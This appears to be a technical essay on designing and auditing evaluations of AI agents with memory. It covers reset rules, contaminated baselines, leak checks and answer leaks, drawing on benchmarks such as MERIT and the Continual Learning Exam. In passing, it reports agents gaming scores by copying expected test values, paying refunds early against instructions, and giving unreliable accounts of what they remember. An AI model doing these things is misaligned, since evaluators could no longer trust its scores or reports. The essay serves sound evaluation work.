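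This test measures how much an agent accumulates about a person. Clearing the store after every task would leave evidence from only the last task, and never clearing it would mix evidence about 50 people. On a scale from 0 to 1, three of the memory systems scored between 0.61 and 0.62 when the reconstructing model could read the entire store. When it could read only the five records the system retrieved for each question, their scores fell to between 0.47 and 0.54.

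Clearing memory between users is wrong for some tests. In *Learning from Others, Acting for You* (2026), 20 simulated users share what their agents have learned. In the main web-navigation test, one user has the demonstrations for a website and another has the test tasks for it. Clearing memory between those two users would remove the experience whose value the researchers wanted to measure, so they start a new memory only when a new trial begins.

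In *Delivered, Not Used* (2026), an agent works through 500 coding tasks from 12 repositories in a fixed order. Each task starts in a fresh environment with its own Docker image, but the agent keeps its memory from the first task to the last. This lets the researchers study whether experience in one repository helps in another.

An evaluator can also prevent the agent from writing memory during the test. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) describes an audit in which every question gets a new session and a fixed piece of memory text that the agent can't modify. The auditor also turned off the harness's automatic search for other resources. In this design, s₀ contains text but is known exactly. The design measures how particular memories affect an answer, but it can't measure whether an agent would have saved them itself.

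### Contaminated baselines

To measure the benefit of memory, an evaluator compares an agent that has memory with a baseline agent that doesn't. If the baseline agent can still read useful old notes, its score rises and the measured benefit shrinks.

Let p₀ be the success rate without memory and p₁ the rate with it. Suppose a fraction c of the baseline episodes can read old notes and succeed as often as episodes with memory. The baseline rate then rises to (1−c)p₀ + cp₁, and the measured benefit falls from p₁ − p₀ to (1−c)(p₁ − p₀). If the true rates are 40% and 60% and a quarter of the baseline episodes are contaminated, the baseline rate rises to 45% and the measured benefit falls from 20 percentage points to 15. The evaluator then needs about 1.8 times as many episodes to detect the smaller difference with the same confidence.

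A single contaminated run can greatly change the result of a small study. *Magnolia* (2026) describes an agent for computational chemistry. On one task, two runs without memory passed 1 and 4 of 10 checks, while the four runs with memory each passed all 10. If the weaker baseline run had found the project's notes and passed every check, the baseline average would have risen from 2.5 to 7, and the measured benefit of memory would have fallen from 7.5 checks to 3.

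Most of the checks that Magnolia failed without memory concerned the project's own conventions, which an agent can't work out from chemistry. If a run without memory gets such a convention right, it is worth checking for a leak, but the correct answer doesn't prove there was one. On another measure, one of Magnolia's runs without memory derived the required numbering convention on its own, so the researchers treated that task as weaker evidence.

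Contamination doesn't show up in every score. In MemAudit, the agent with no memory completed 99.9% of its tasks, the same as most of the agents with memory. Old notes could hardly have raised that figure, so the completion rate can't be used to check whether the baseline was free of them.

The error goes in other directions under different assumptions. If notes do harm, a contaminated baseline scores lower, so the measured harm is too small. This is realistic, since an outdated setting in Magnolia's memory reappeared in its runs until someone corrected the note. If old notes reach the agent with memory, they can make memory look more useful than it is. If the baseline finds notes about the exact tasks in the test while the agent with memory starts with an empty store, memory can appear to lower the score.

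When two agents are tested on the same machine, the second can benefit from what the first saved. If the agent with memory goes first, the baseline can find all of its notes. Testing the baseline first helps only if the baseline saves nothing, and it may well save something in a harness like Claude Code, where memory is on by default. A baseline without a memory tool can also use leftover workspace files as a substitute. Separate machines prevent the two agents from using each other's files, but each agent still needs a reset between its own attempts. Dong and colleagues base their main results on runs with memory off partly to keep repeated attempts independent.

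### Checking that the reset worked

One way to check a reset is to plant a unique marker in one session and look for it in the next. *Session Isolation (Claude Managed Agent)*, a test from the AI evaluation software company LatticeFlow, does this separately for memory and files.

In the memory test, the evaluator tells the agent a randomly generated secret in session A and asks whether the agent knows it in session B. A second model judges the reply so that a paraphrase also counts as a leak. In the file test, the agent writes a unique string to a file in session A, and the evaluator checks the tool's result to confirm that the write succeeded. In session B, the evaluator asks the agent for the file's contents and searches every successful tool result for the string.

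The two tests can disagree. In one of LatticeFlow's examples, the agent passed the memory test by replying in session B that it had no access to previous conversations, but a file-reading tool then returned the string from session A. An agent's account of what it remembers is therefore weak evidence, and the evaluator also needs to search the tool results.

If a marker doesn't reappear after a reset, the agent may never have saved it. LatticeFlow confirms that the agent wrote the file but has no equivalent check for the secret. Claude Code saves only what it judges useful for later conversations, so it might discard a random string and still save a real lesson from the same session. A better marker looks like something worth keeping, such as an invented rule that kettle claims go to "desk Q7X4". The evaluator should first run the test with the reset turned off to check that the marker reappears.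 If it doesn't, its absence after a reset is little evidence that the reset worked.

A memory system can also save a marker and fail to retrieve it. In MemJoin, Mem0 stored all three parts of a private fact (the service, place and date) in 99.7% of attempts, but all three reached the agent in only 64.8%. LangMem stored all three in just 60.2% of attempts. These were ordinary facts and the agent wasn't asked for them directly, so the rates for a marker could differ. Still, the evaluator should search the store as well as the agent's answers.

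Repeating the test helps when retrieval is unreliable. If a leak brings the marker back with probability d each time, n independent tests all miss it with probability (1−d)ⁿ. At d = 0.65, one test misses the leak 35% of the time, and three all miss it about 4% of the time. Repetition can't find a leak through a path without a marker, because d is zero there. For example, an evaluator can't detect an installed refund script with a marker in the memory database. The evaluator therefore needs a different marker in each of the eight places, which also shows where a leak came from. The test sessions should be separate from the scored ones, since the markers would otherwise become leftovers.

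File hashes can reveal changes that nobody thought to mark. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing a single character almost certainly changes the code. The evaluator records the name and hash of every file in the starting state and compares them with those found after the reset. Comparing the names reveals any new files. The comparison can't detect changes outside the folders it includes, account-level memory on a provider's servers, or code that a running program has already loaded.

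A file's hash can change even if the agent never edited the file. In *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026), a study of coding agents, the hash check on a test file failed in every run because the project's automatic formatter had re-wrapped two lines of comments. The researchers had to read the transcripts to establish that no agent had edited the file. Database files can also change when the records in them haven't, so it is better to export the records and compare those.

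The third check is to log every time the agent reads its memory. If the log of a baseline run contains a read, the reset failed or the memory wasn't off. An empty log doesn't prove that the store was empty, because the agent may not have tried to read it. In one control run in *Delivery, Not Storage*, the agent made no memory calls in 114 turns, even though the store contained four relevant notes and the agent had the tools and instructions to use them. A marker in that store would never have appeared in an answer.

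Logging only tool calls can miss memory use. In other runs of the same study, the harness put memory content directly into the context, where the model could use it without a tool call. An agent can also bypass the memory tool by opening a memory file with a shell command. The evaluator should therefore record the full text that the harness sends to the model and, if possible, every file the agent opens. In Anthropic's Claude Code, a hook (a script that the harness runs at set events) can log each instruction file as it loads.

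These logs can be another source of leaks. Claude Code's transcripts are unencrypted text files that include the contents of files the agent read and the output of its commands, so an agent with access to the folder could recover an earlier attempt almost in full. Before the next episode begins, the evaluator should move the logs to a machine the agent can't reach.

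## Four combinations of resetting the environment and the agent

At each episode boundary, an evaluator can reset the environment, the agent, both, or neither. A full reset restores both. An environment-only reset lets the agent keep its memory. An agent-only reset clears the agent's memory but leaves the environment as it was at the end of the last episode. With no reset, both carry over to the next episode.

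### Two refund tickets from one customer

A customer buys a kettle for $30 and a toaster for $40 in one order. On Monday she writes that the kettle arrived cracked. The support agent asks for a photograph, refunds $30 and saves a note that damage claims need a photograph. On Thursday she writes that the toaster has a broken lever. The agent passes Thursday's ticket if it obtains a photograph and refunds exactly $40.

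If the evaluator restores the environment between the tickets, someone has to prepare a database for Thursday. That database should show a correct $30 refund for the kettle, whatever the agent did on Monday.

| Rule | What Thursday's ticket starts from | What a success shows |
|---|---|---|
| Full reset | Empty notes and the prepared database | The agent can handle this ticket with no earlier experience |
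| Environment-only reset | Monday's notes and the prepared database | The agent can handle the ticket with its notes, which helped if it succeeds more often than after a full reset |
| Agent-only reset | Empty notes and the database as the agent left it | The agent can work from the records that Monday's episode left |
| No reset | Monday's notes and the database as the agent left it | The agent can continue from its own earlier work, with help from its notes, the records or neither |

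The rules differ most when the agent makes a mistake on Monday. Suppose it refunds the whole $70 by mistake. After a full reset, the agent still fails Monday's ticket, but the mistake doesn't affect later tickets. After an environment-only reset, the database is correct again, but the agent's notes may still record a $70 refund, so it may wrongly tell the customer that she already has her money.

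After an agent-only reset, the agent finds an order with nothing left to refund, and the payment service rejects the $40 refund. However skilled the agent is, it cannot pass the ticket as the evaluator scores it. With no reset, the agent has the same problem and may also have saved a note telling it to refund whole orders, which could lead it to mishandle other customers' tickets.

One success proves little under any reset rule because the agent might have succeeded anyway, so the evaluator needs success rates over many pairs of tickets. Suppose the agent passes the second ticket 40% of the time after a full reset, 55% after an environment-only reset, 35% after an agent-only reset and 60% with no reset. Memory then adds 15 percentage points in a prepared environment and 25 in an inherited one. An evaluator who tried only the full reset and no reset would find a gain of 20 points and couldn't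 tell how much came from memory.

Memory can help more in the inherited environment because notes and records are sometimes useful only together. A note of where the agent saved the customer's photograph is useless if the evaluator has deleted the folder. To compare the rules fairly, the evaluator can save copies of the agent state and the environment when Monday's ticket closes, so that all four versions of Thursday's ticket follow the same Monday run.

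### An agent that stays in the same building

*Benchmarking Agent Memory in Interdependent Multi-Session Agentic Tasks* (He, Wang et al., 2026) lists WebArena, WebShop and SWE-bench among the benchmarks with independent tasks. Such tasks suit a full reset, but the evaluator can change the rule. When WebArena-Pro's websites are freshly restored, an agent without memory gets a full reset, while an agent that keeps a notes file gets an environment-only reset.

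*RL²* trained its network under the environment-only rule, and *VRL-Bench* uses it for repeated attempts at one task. The rule also suits a robot that works in one building and meets a new request each time. *Beyond Episodic Evaluation* (Cai, Janga and colleagues, 2026) studied this case with embodied question answering, in which an agent moves through a building to answer questions such as "What color is the mug on the kitchen counter?"

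The researchers took questions from an existing benchmark, OpenEQA, and grouped them by building. Most buildings had 10 to 13 questions. They shuffled each group once and gave every agent the questions in that order under two conditions. In one, they cleared the agent's memory before each question. In the other, the agent kept its memory until it had answered all the questions about the building. Model weights stayed fixed, and none of the agents received extra training for long sequences.

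This is a convenient test of memory because looking around a building doesn't change it. With no orders or files to restore, the two conditions differ almost entirely in what the agent remembers. The four agents were existing systems with different kinds of memory.

| Agent | What it remembers | Success, memory cleared | Success, memory kept | Path length, cleared / kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploreEQA | A flat map of where the robot can move | 43.8% | 46.5% | 84.3 m / 84.3 m |
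| MemoryEQA | Separate images, each with a position and a description | 61.0% | 62.4% | 43.6 m / 43.9 m |
| 3D-Mem | Images tied to positions in a 3D map | 25.5% | 58.8% | 5.6 m / 2.6 m |
| Uni-NaVid | A short window of recent images | 36.4% | 37.3% | 12.2 m / 12.4 m |

Keeping memory more than doubled 3D-Mem's success rate and cut its path length by about half. The other three agents gained less than three points each. Cai and colleagues attribute these small gains to a different limitation in each agent. ExploreEQA's map records where the robot has been but not what it saw. MemoryEQA stores many images but doesn't combine them into a single representation of the building. Uni-NaVid was trained on single questions, so it didn't learn to use a history that spans several.

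They conclude that memory has to be tied to positions in space to be useful from one question to the next. The results fit that explanation, but the four agents differ in much more than memory. 3D-Mem also had the most room to improve, since it had the lowest success rate when memory was cleared. Even with its memory kept, it did slightly worse than MemoryEQA did with its memory cleared.

3D-Mem also moved far less than the others. An agent that sees little of a building on each question has more to gain from keeping what it saw. In one example, 3D-Mem without memory was asked the color of a smoke detector and described a coat closet, but with memory it answered correctly from what it had seen during an earlier question. A further test could let the agent explore for longer on each question with its memory cleared. If its success rate then approached 58.8%, much of the benefit would come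 from accumulated exploration, which other forms of memory might also preserve.

Cai and colleagues repeated the comparison on a four-legged robot in a lab, a lobby and a hallway. The robot returned to the same starting point before every question, which reset its position, the main thing the previous episode had changed. Each agent was asked 15 questions per condition indoors, five in each place. 3D-Mem's score rose from 20% to 40%, or from three correct answers to six. MemoryEQA answered one more question correctly and ExploreEQA one fewer. Uni-NaVid, which was also tested on a roof terrace, scored 15% in both conditions. There were too few questions to rank the agents, though 3D-Mem also improved in the simulation.

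### An empty memory in a used environment

Few benchmarks are designed with an agent-only reset, but evaluators often create one by accident. This happens when an agent without memory works on WebArena sites that still contain its earlier edits, or in a repository whose git history still shows earlier attempts.

A deliberate version would test how well an agent hands over its work. The support agent could comment on Monday's ticket that it had refunded the kettle and was still waiting for the customer to return it. On Thursday, an agent with empty notes would have to find that comment and act on it. Success would depend on how clearly the agent wrote on Monday and how carefully it read on Thursday.

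Two agents compared under this rule may face different tickets on Thursday, because each inherits its own edits to the database. To measure how well each agent continues existing work, the evaluator can give both a copy of the database as a third agent left it on Monday. To measure the quality of the records each agent leaves, the evaluator can have one fixed agent continue from each set.

### When nothing is reset

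*Memorizing Who, Knowing How* (Qin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces PraxisMemBench, a benchmark for personal assistants that carries both the agent and the environment forward. Its test set follows 20 fictional users through 25 sessions each. The agent works in simulated applications such as a calendar, an online shop and a ticket system. It has to remember facts about the user ("personal memory") and ways of doing things ("procedural memory"). Of the 360 tasks that involve using an application or producing a document, 303 require both kinds of memory.

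One of these tasks resembles the refund tickets. A user asks the agent to move the payment for a pending order from her personal card to the account that fits her work. The agent has to remember the procedure, which is to confirm that the order is pending and then look up the available payment methods. It also has to remember enough about her job to choose among three company cards.

Each session opens a new conversation but keeps the memory store and the application data from the previous session. The evaluator adds whatever the new task needs, such as an order to return, and changes nothing else, so anything the agent has deleted or altered stays that way. Qin and colleagues call the result "state drift" and count any later failures it causes in the agent's score.

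A low rate of lasting damage can add up over 25 sessions. Suppose an agent succeeds in 80% of sessions when its applications are intact, and each earlier session has a 2% chance of having left damage that makes the current one fail. By session 25, the success rate is 0.8 × 0.98²⁴, or about 49%. The average over all 25 sessions is about 63%, compared with 80% if the evaluator repaired the applications before every session. The success rate falls because the agent's earlier mistakes make its starting states harder, not because the agent becomes less able.

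Mistaken notes are a second way for an agent's errors to cause damage. A $70 refund affects one order, but a note saying to refund whole orders can affect every later order until the agent corrects the note. Memory can also limit the damage if the agent remembers its mistake and knows why the payment service is rejecting the refund.

Counting these later failures is realistic, since errors in a company's database remain until someone fixes them. It also makes the score harder to interpret, because one bad decision in session 3 can make an agent fail as many sessions as five separate bad decisions. An evaluator can tell these cases apart by rerunning each session from a correct starting state. Qin and colleagues did something similar when they trained their memory manager, PraxisMem. Each practice update began from a correct memory store, so mistakes from earlier sessions didn't affect it,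 but the memory evolved freely during the benchmark itself.

PraxisMem had a session success rate of 40.78%, compared with 20.60% for Claude Code's built-in memory, each measured in a single run. The table below shows the separate results for tasks that involve using applications, including a control that gave the agent the correct memories.

| Memory | Session success | Required steps completed |
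|---|---|---|
| Claude Code's built-in memory | 22.4% | 71.9% |
| PraxisMem | 37.9% | 80.9% |
| Correct memories supplied | 83.9% | 93.6% |

The large gap between the control and the other two suggests that poor memory is the main difficulty. The gap doesn't isolate the effect of poor memory, because an agent with the right memories also makes fewer mistakes that damage the applications. For these tasks, a session counts as a success if the agent scores at least 0.75 on each type of memory involved, even if it doesn't finish the job. The success measure can therefore miss some of the harm caused by drift.

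Agents scored lower on facts and procedures more than a week old than on those from the past week, by 15.3 points with a memory system called MemOS and by 30.0 points for an agent that kept past sessions in its context. The second drop was larger because that agent could hold only 128,000 tokens (units of text), while a user's full history averaged about 664,000, so the harness had discarded the oldest part. But old information tends to matter in later sessions, when the applications have also had more time to drift, so drift may explain some of the lower scores. To separate the effect of drift from that of the information's age, an evaluator would need a second run that restores the applications before each session and leaves the agent's memory alone.

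### Linked sessions in MemoryArena

Many benchmarks use one reset rule between tasks and another within a task. MemoryArena, the benchmark by He and colleagues, gives the agent an empty memory at the start of each task and lets it keep that memory through the task's 2 to 16 linked sessions. In one shopping task, the agent first buys the cheapest suitable camera body. In the next session, it must buy the highest-rated lens that fits. The new instructions don't identify the camera, and the agent no longer has the transcript of the first session, so it has to rely on its memory.

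Emptying the memory between tasks limits how far a mistake can spread. If the agent remembers the wrong camera, it may buy the wrong lens and then the wrong accessories, but it starts the next shopping task without that error. Within a task, success fell in later sessions for every method tested.

The scoring unit also affects the results here. Claude Sonnet 4.5, with its whole history in context, made 79% of individual purchases correctly but completed only 12% of the six-item bundles. Even if each purchase had an independent 79% chance of success, all six would be correct only about 24% of the time. No agent completed any group travel plan, in which each traveler's requests depend on what earlier travelers chose. He and colleagues mostly used GPT-5.1-mini, a small model from 2025, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents.

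Their main results don't include an agent whose memory is emptied between linked sessions. Instead, they designed tasks that should require memory. For the web-search tasks, they removed questions that a model with search tools could answer in one interaction, then split the rest into steps that build on one another. Success therefore probably depended on memory, but the shopping tasks list the available products, so an agent could still guess the right lens for a camera it has forgotten.

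### The Continual Learning Exam

The *Continual Learning Exam* uses three reset rules at once. Each of its 120 tasks has five levels, which are separate assignments in the same job. In one task, the agent works for a team that uses an old version of a processor design. The agent first lists which later bug fixes affect the team's chips, then uses that list to diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes, prepare a security review and write to customers about the remaining faults.

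| Boundary | Application data and files | Agent's memory |
|---|---|---|
| Between two levels of a task | Carry over | Carries over |
| Between two tasks | Start afresh for the new task | Carries over |

Under the third rule, each submission goes to a separate grading agent in a fresh container that the agent under test can't reach. Files from grading one submission therefore can't carry over to the next, and the agent under test can't look up the scoring criteria in the container.

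The exam therefore resets nothing between levels and only the environment between tasks. In 88 of the 120 tasks, the instructions or scoring criteria for a later level refer to files from an earlier one. Because the agent keeps its memory between tasks, something it learns in an accounting task, such as how to upload a spreadsheet, may help it in a hospital task much later.

Seventeen combinations of harness and model each worked through all 120 tasks twice, in the same order and with fixed weights. In the first run, the agent could submit once per level and received no diagnostic feedback. In the second, an agent that failed a level learned which category of the scoring criteria it had failed and could revise its work once. Sixteen of the 17 combinations completed more levels in the second run, and the median gain was 5.3 percentage points. Claude Code with Opus 5 did best, rising from 42.17%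 to 47.67%. Claude Code with Sonnet 5 gained the most, rising from 27.00% to 40.17%.

An agent that fails a level can't continue with that task, and any levels it never reached count as failures. The published pass rates imply that Opus 5 attempted 378 levels in its second run and passed 286, or about 76%. Its completion rate was only 47.67% because the 222 levels it never reached were also counted. An early mistake can therefore lower the score even if it does no lasting damage to the files or the notes.

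None of these figures isolates the effect of carried memory, because the agents kept their memory in both runs. The 5.3-point gain measures the combined effect of feedback and a second chance. An agent can benefit from both within a single level without remembering anything afterwards. Some agents may also have saved lessons from the feedback and used them in later tasks, but the gain doesn't separate that benefit from the immediate one.

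The gain also includes ordinary variation between runs. A second chance can't by itself make an agent pass level 1 less often, yet the Hermes harness with DeepSeek V4 Pro fell from 56.67% to 55.83% on that level. Such a small drop could be due to random variation or to differences in what the agent had saved during the two runs.

In the second run, the median pass rate was 55% on level 2, among tasks where the agent had passed level 1, and 80% on level 5, among tasks where it had passed level 4. This increase may partly reflect learning, but only the tasks that suited an agent best reached level 5. The *Continual Learning Exam* paper acknowledges that both this selection and the agent's accumulated experience affect the rate.

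The paper also describes the missing comparison, in which the evaluator would reset the harness to its initial state before each task and keep the model, tasks, feedback and budgets the same. The difference between these results and those under the published rule would measure how much knowledge from earlier tasks contributes. To measure the value of notes passed between levels within a task, the evaluator would also have to clear the agent's memory between levels but keep the application data, which is an agent-only reset.

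Suppose an agent completes 48% of levels when it keeps its memory throughout, 45% when the evaluator clears its memory before each task, and 35% when the evaluator clears it before each level. Knowledge from other tasks would then add 3 percentage points, and notes from earlier levels of the same task would add 10. The model, the harness and the files left by earlier levels would account for the remaining 35%.

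The exam's software also lets an evaluator remove inherited mistakes by starting an agent at, say, level 3 with correct files from levels 1 and 2 already in place. Comparing the agent's level 3 results from this start with those it gets after reaching level 3 by itself could show how much its own earlier files help or hurt. The comparison should use the same tasks in both conditions, because an agent reaches level 3 by itself only on tasks where it has already done well. All the published results come from runs that started at level 1.

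### Resets that the agent calls for

In some tests, the agent decides when to reset the environment. In *Explore, Execute, Evolve*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave general-purpose models control of a simulated robot arm. The ten tasks, from a benchmark called LIBERO-10, included putting two cans in a basket and closing a drawer. Each agent tried every task from four starting arrangements, making 40 cases, and had up to four hours per case. If an attempt went badly, the agent could call a reset function and begin a new episode. A case ended when the agent succeeded, gave up or ran out of time.

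This is an environment-only reset at a moment of the agent's choosing. The cans go back to where they started, but the agent can still use what it learned, such as the height of the table. A case therefore has two success rates, one for the first episode and one for the end of the case. The results without any skills saved from earlier work were:

| Model | First-episode success | Final success | Average episodes | Average time |
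|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 72.5% | 100% | 1.5 | 18.5 min |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.5% | 82.5% | 9.2 | 94.5 min |
| Fable 5.1 | 85.0% | 97.5% | 2.5 | 34.8 min |
| Opus 5 | 60.0% | 100% | 1.9 | 80.9 min |

The two rates give different rankings. Fable 5.1 had the highest success rate on the first episode but was slightly behind Astra and Opus 5 on final success. The choice of measure also changes how useful saved skills appear. When Xie and colleagues gave Astra skills from earlier successful work, its first-episode success rose from 72.5% to 97.5%, but its final success couldn't rise because it was already 100%.

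An agent's final success rate can also rise through repeated attempts alone, without any learning. If every attempt had an independent 27.5% chance of success, an agent that learned nothing would succeed at least once in nine attempts about 94% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol's rise from 27.5% to 82.5% is therefore not evidence that it learned between resets. The calculation is rough because some tasks are much harder than others, and repeated attempts help less on those. A better test would compare the agent with one that has the same number of attempts but starts each episode with an empty context.

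First-episode success also has limits, because an agent that never calls for a reset can spend hours on trial and error within its first episode. Opus 5 succeeded in 60% of its first episodes but completed only 17.5% of the cases within 30 minutes. The evaluator should therefore report the time taken and the number of resets alongside both success rates.

On physical robots, Xie and colleagues allowed one episode of up to an hour per trial, so first-episode and final success were the same.

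## How leaked answers in memory raise scores

An answer leak occurs when an agent receives a task's answer or finished result without solving the task. An agent without memory can use a leaked answer only while it is in context, but an agent that saves the answer can use it in any later episode until someone resets the memory store.

The toaster ticket, whose correct outcome is a refund of exactly $40, shows six routes an answer can take.

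| Route | What the agent or environment keeps | When it comes back | Why the score rises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label shown after the task | A note: "toaster ticket, refund $40" | The same ticket appears again, or another with the same answer | The agent copies the amount |
| Grader's message | A note: "must be $40, not $70" | The agent retries, or meets a similar ticket | The agent corrects the amount without knowing why it was wrong |
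| Test output | A failed check that printed "expected 40.00" | The agent faces the same check again | The agent writes the expected number into its result |
| Wording of a question | The text "Has she received her $40 for the toaster?" | At once, or when a later question asks for the amount | The agent reads the amount in the question |
| Record left in the environment | An old refund entry in the order database | The agent looks up the order | The agent repeats the recorded amount |
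| Task finished early | The refund itself | The evaluator inspects the database | The check passes whatever the agent does |

The first three routes raise a score only if a later scored task, either a retry or a similar task, needs the same answer. The other three can raise the score of the current task, even if the agent has saved nothing.

### Labels, grader messages and test output

Benchmarks differ in the feedback they give agents after each task. *Evo-Memory* (2025) gives agents a stream of tasks, including science questions and competition mathematics, and uses a correctness signal as feedback. If the agent was right, it can save its own answer marked as correct, which is as good as having the label. If it was wrong, the signal reveals less than the label would, but on a four-option question it still raises the chance that a later guess is correct from 25% to 33%.

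An evaluator can measure how much an agent depends on labels by testing it with and without them. *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025) runs this test on a method that collects lessons in the agent's instructions. On AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, the method beat its baseline by an average of 14.8% even when the model that wrote the lessons couldn't see the true labels.

Labels can also leak into memory undetected if a check compares only the tasks. In *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?*, Grynets, Babenko and colleagues (2026) audited their own agent, which translates database code from Oracle to PostgreSQL. They scored each translation from 0 to 1 by its agreement with a reference example. Memory raised the average score by 0.015, and automatic tests had confirmed that no held-out task shared an identifier with a stored training pair.

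The 1,833 pairs in the collection had only 664 distinct reference answers, so two tasks with different identifiers could have the same answer. The audit found that 72% of the held-out tasks shared their reference answer with a training pair. On the 103 that didn't, the gain from memory was 0.002, with a 95% interval from −0.008 to 0.011.

Grynets and colleagues also wrote a program that used no model and just copied the reference from the most similar training task. It scored 0.222, while the best agent scored 0.163. A program like this is easy to run as a check on any agent with a memory store. If copying does as well as the agent, a high score is poor evidence of problem solving.

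A grader's message can reveal an answer while seeming only to describe a mistake. In *Self-Reflective APIs*, Canedo and Chethan (2026) tested agents on a recipe service that rejected requests for breaking rules a model couldn't guess, such as one requiring a particular certified brand of gluten-free flour. They compared plain-English explanations of each error with structured suggestions that included the exact fix. In an early version, the two performed about equally well. An audit then found answers in the service's error messages and in the task prompts. With the leaks removed, the structured suggestions raised task completion by 36.7 to 40.0 percentage points for the two Anthropic models.

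In this case the leak helped the weaker condition and so hid a real difference between conditions. If an agent with a memory store saved the brand name from such a message, it could also pass later flour tasks on the first attempt. That would be fair if the real service sends everyone the same message, but a leak if only the benchmark's grader writes it. The *Continual Learning Exam* reveals less because it names only the category of the criterion that the agent failed.

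Test output can also leak answers. Software tests often print the expected value beside the actual one, and an agent can save the expected value or write a script that returns it for that one case. An agent may fairly learn from tests that come with the project, since developers also see the output of their own tests, but not from the hidden tests that determine its score. *EvoAgentBench* (2026) uses separate tasks for learning and scoring. While a method is building its memory, it receives prompts and test outcomes only from training tasks. It receives a scored task's prompt only when the agent attempts that task, and it receives nothing else from the task then.

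### Questions that contain their own answers

*Caching for the Future* (Bhandari, Wadhwani and colleagues, 2026) includes an unusually detailed audit of leaked wording. It describes a memory system that gives each memory its own rate of expiry. The system is modeled on the western scrub jay, which remembers what food it stored, where and when, and leaves the worms once they have had time to rot. The benchmark built to test it has 20 instances, each containing 96 memories about fictional people and a set of questions asked after different delays.

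Before running the reported experiments, they audited the benchmark and found that 104 of its 1,200 questions (8.7%) contained the answer in their wording. These questions asked whether a fact was still current. For example, "Is Maya still working in Leeds?" gives away the city. It also makes the stored memory easier to find, because the question and the memory share a distinctive word.

The leak could have changed the results. If a system correctly answers 40% of clean questions and all leaked questions, the leak adds about 5 percentage points to its score. In the final results, the systems that answered by returning a stored memory scored between 35.2% and 39.4%, a range of only 4.2 points.

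Bhandari and colleagues changed the template to ask only whether a person's city or job had changed recently. A language model, instructed not to reveal the answer, then rephrased each question. A program rejected any question that contained the answer's exact text and used the plain template instead. The measured leak rate fell to zero, although a search for exact text can miss a paraphrase.

*GroundEval* (2026) reduces the risk earlier by withholding the true answer from the model that words its questions. That model gets only details such as the person, the date and the type of event. A program still checks the finished wording, since the model could guess the answer or repeat a revealing identifier.

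The scrub-jay audit also found that the 20 instances shared only five pools of memories, so the benchmark provided five independent samples instead of 20. If instances with the same pool produce identical results, the true standard error is twice what an evaluator would calculate by treating all 20 as independent. Reused pools can also cause leaks if the evaluator doesn't empty the memory store between instances. Bhandari and colleagues gave every instance its own pool. They judged that the leaked answers and the reused pools would both have materially inflated the baseline scores.

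Question wording that gives away the answer also helps an agent with no memory, so it shrinks the measured benefit of memory, much as old notes in a baseline do. If one question in ten contains its answer and both agents get those right, true success rates of 10% without memory and 60% with it become 19% and 64%, and the gap narrows from 50 to 45 percentage points.

### Facts planted in MERIT

The benchmark MERIT, which Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, introduced, tests whether agents act on facts from earlier episodes. It covers customer support, IT operations and personal assistance. The agent talks to a simulated user and calls tools that read and change a database. The benchmark groups its episodes into "arcs" of four to six that involve the same people and records, and an arc can include four kinds of episode:

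- In a planting episode, the user establishes a fact, such as an agreed partial refund, and tells the agent not to act on it yet.
- In an updating episode, the user revises the fact.
- In a probing episode, the agent needs the fact to succeed, but the new instructions don't contain it.
- An independent episode needs nothing from earlier ones.

MERIT checks for leaks when it generates the tasks. The needed value must not appear in the probing episode's inputs or in the database's starting contents, and the agent must not be able to derive it with the tools. No two facts in an arc may have the same value, because in early runs an agent could get one task's answer from another.

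The no-memory agent provides a second check. In two separate sets of runs, it scored 0.000 on dependent tasks, which need an earlier fact, in all nine combinations of domain and difficulty. It scored between 0.83 and 1.00 on independent tasks, so its failures weren't due to difficulty with the tools. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 also scored zero without memory in smaller tests, so a stronger model probably couldn't guess the facts. In a later, larger set of runs, the no-memory score on updated facts was between 0.00 and 0.05, so an occasional success was possible.

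With memory, agents scored from 0.55 to 1.00 on the easy dependent tasks, which require one fact. The lowest score came from a structured fact store in IT operations, where the model that extracted facts from the conversations missed some. Because the no-memory score was zero, each score equals the measured gain from memory.

The hard tasks include an episode that updates a value, and the agent must use the latest one. The following results are from GPT-4.1-mini, the first model tested.

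| Memory | Success on updated facts, range over three domains |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00 |
| Full transcripts of earlier episodes | 0.95–1.00 |
| Fact store that overwrites old values | 0.75–1.00 |
| Summary rewritten after each episode | 0.70–1.00 |
| Fact store combined with retrieval | 0.50–0.80 |
| Retrieval by similarity of meaning | 0.35–0.70 |

Retrieval did worst because it returned old and new values together, with nothing to show which was newer. It gave the agent the latest value in 55 probing episodes, but the agent acted on that value in only 30 of them. A test that only asked the agent to recite the amount could have missed those failures.

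### Refunds paid too early

In MERIT's first runs, some agents ignored the instruction to wait and paid the refund during the planting episode. The refund was already in the database when the probing episode began, so the scoring program recorded a success that the agent had not earned in that episode. This could happen even if the agent had no memory.

Mishra and Mishra solved the problem with delta scoring, which counts a success only if the goal became true during the episode. Let c₀ be 1 if the goal is already true when the episode starts, and 0 otherwise. Let c₁ be the same for the end of the episode. Ordinary scoring uses c₁ alone, while delta scoring uses

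c₁ × (1 − c₀)

An early refund makes c₀ equal to 1, so the probing episode scores zero whatever the agent does next.

Of 9,940 episodes, 22 were probing episodes that began with the goal already met. Even these few could distort the results because, judging by the published scores, each combination of domain, difficulty and memory type had only about 20 probing episodes. One false success would have raised a no-memory score from 0.00 to 0.05, and several in the same combination would have made it look as if the tasks didn't need memory.

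Delta scoring also gives a zero to an agent that remembers having paid a refund and correctly doesn't pay it again. The zero is defensible when measuring memory, because a refund already in the database doesn't show whether the agent still knows the amount, and the agent disobeyed an instruction by paying early. An evaluator who also wants to know whether the agent would have remembered can restore the database before the probing episode.

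A record can reveal the answer without completing the task. Suppose the agent writes "agreed refund: $18" in the order's comments during the planting episode. The goal is still unmet, so c₀ is 0, but an agent with an empty memory store can read the comment and pay the right amount. MERIT's check of the starting database can't catch this, because the agent writes the comment later. Judging by the no-memory scores, this probably happened rarely in MERIT, but it could happen more often with an agent that leaves more comments. Git history left by earlier attempts can leak answers in the same way. Mishra and Mishra recommend checking both the prompts and the state of the environment for leaks.

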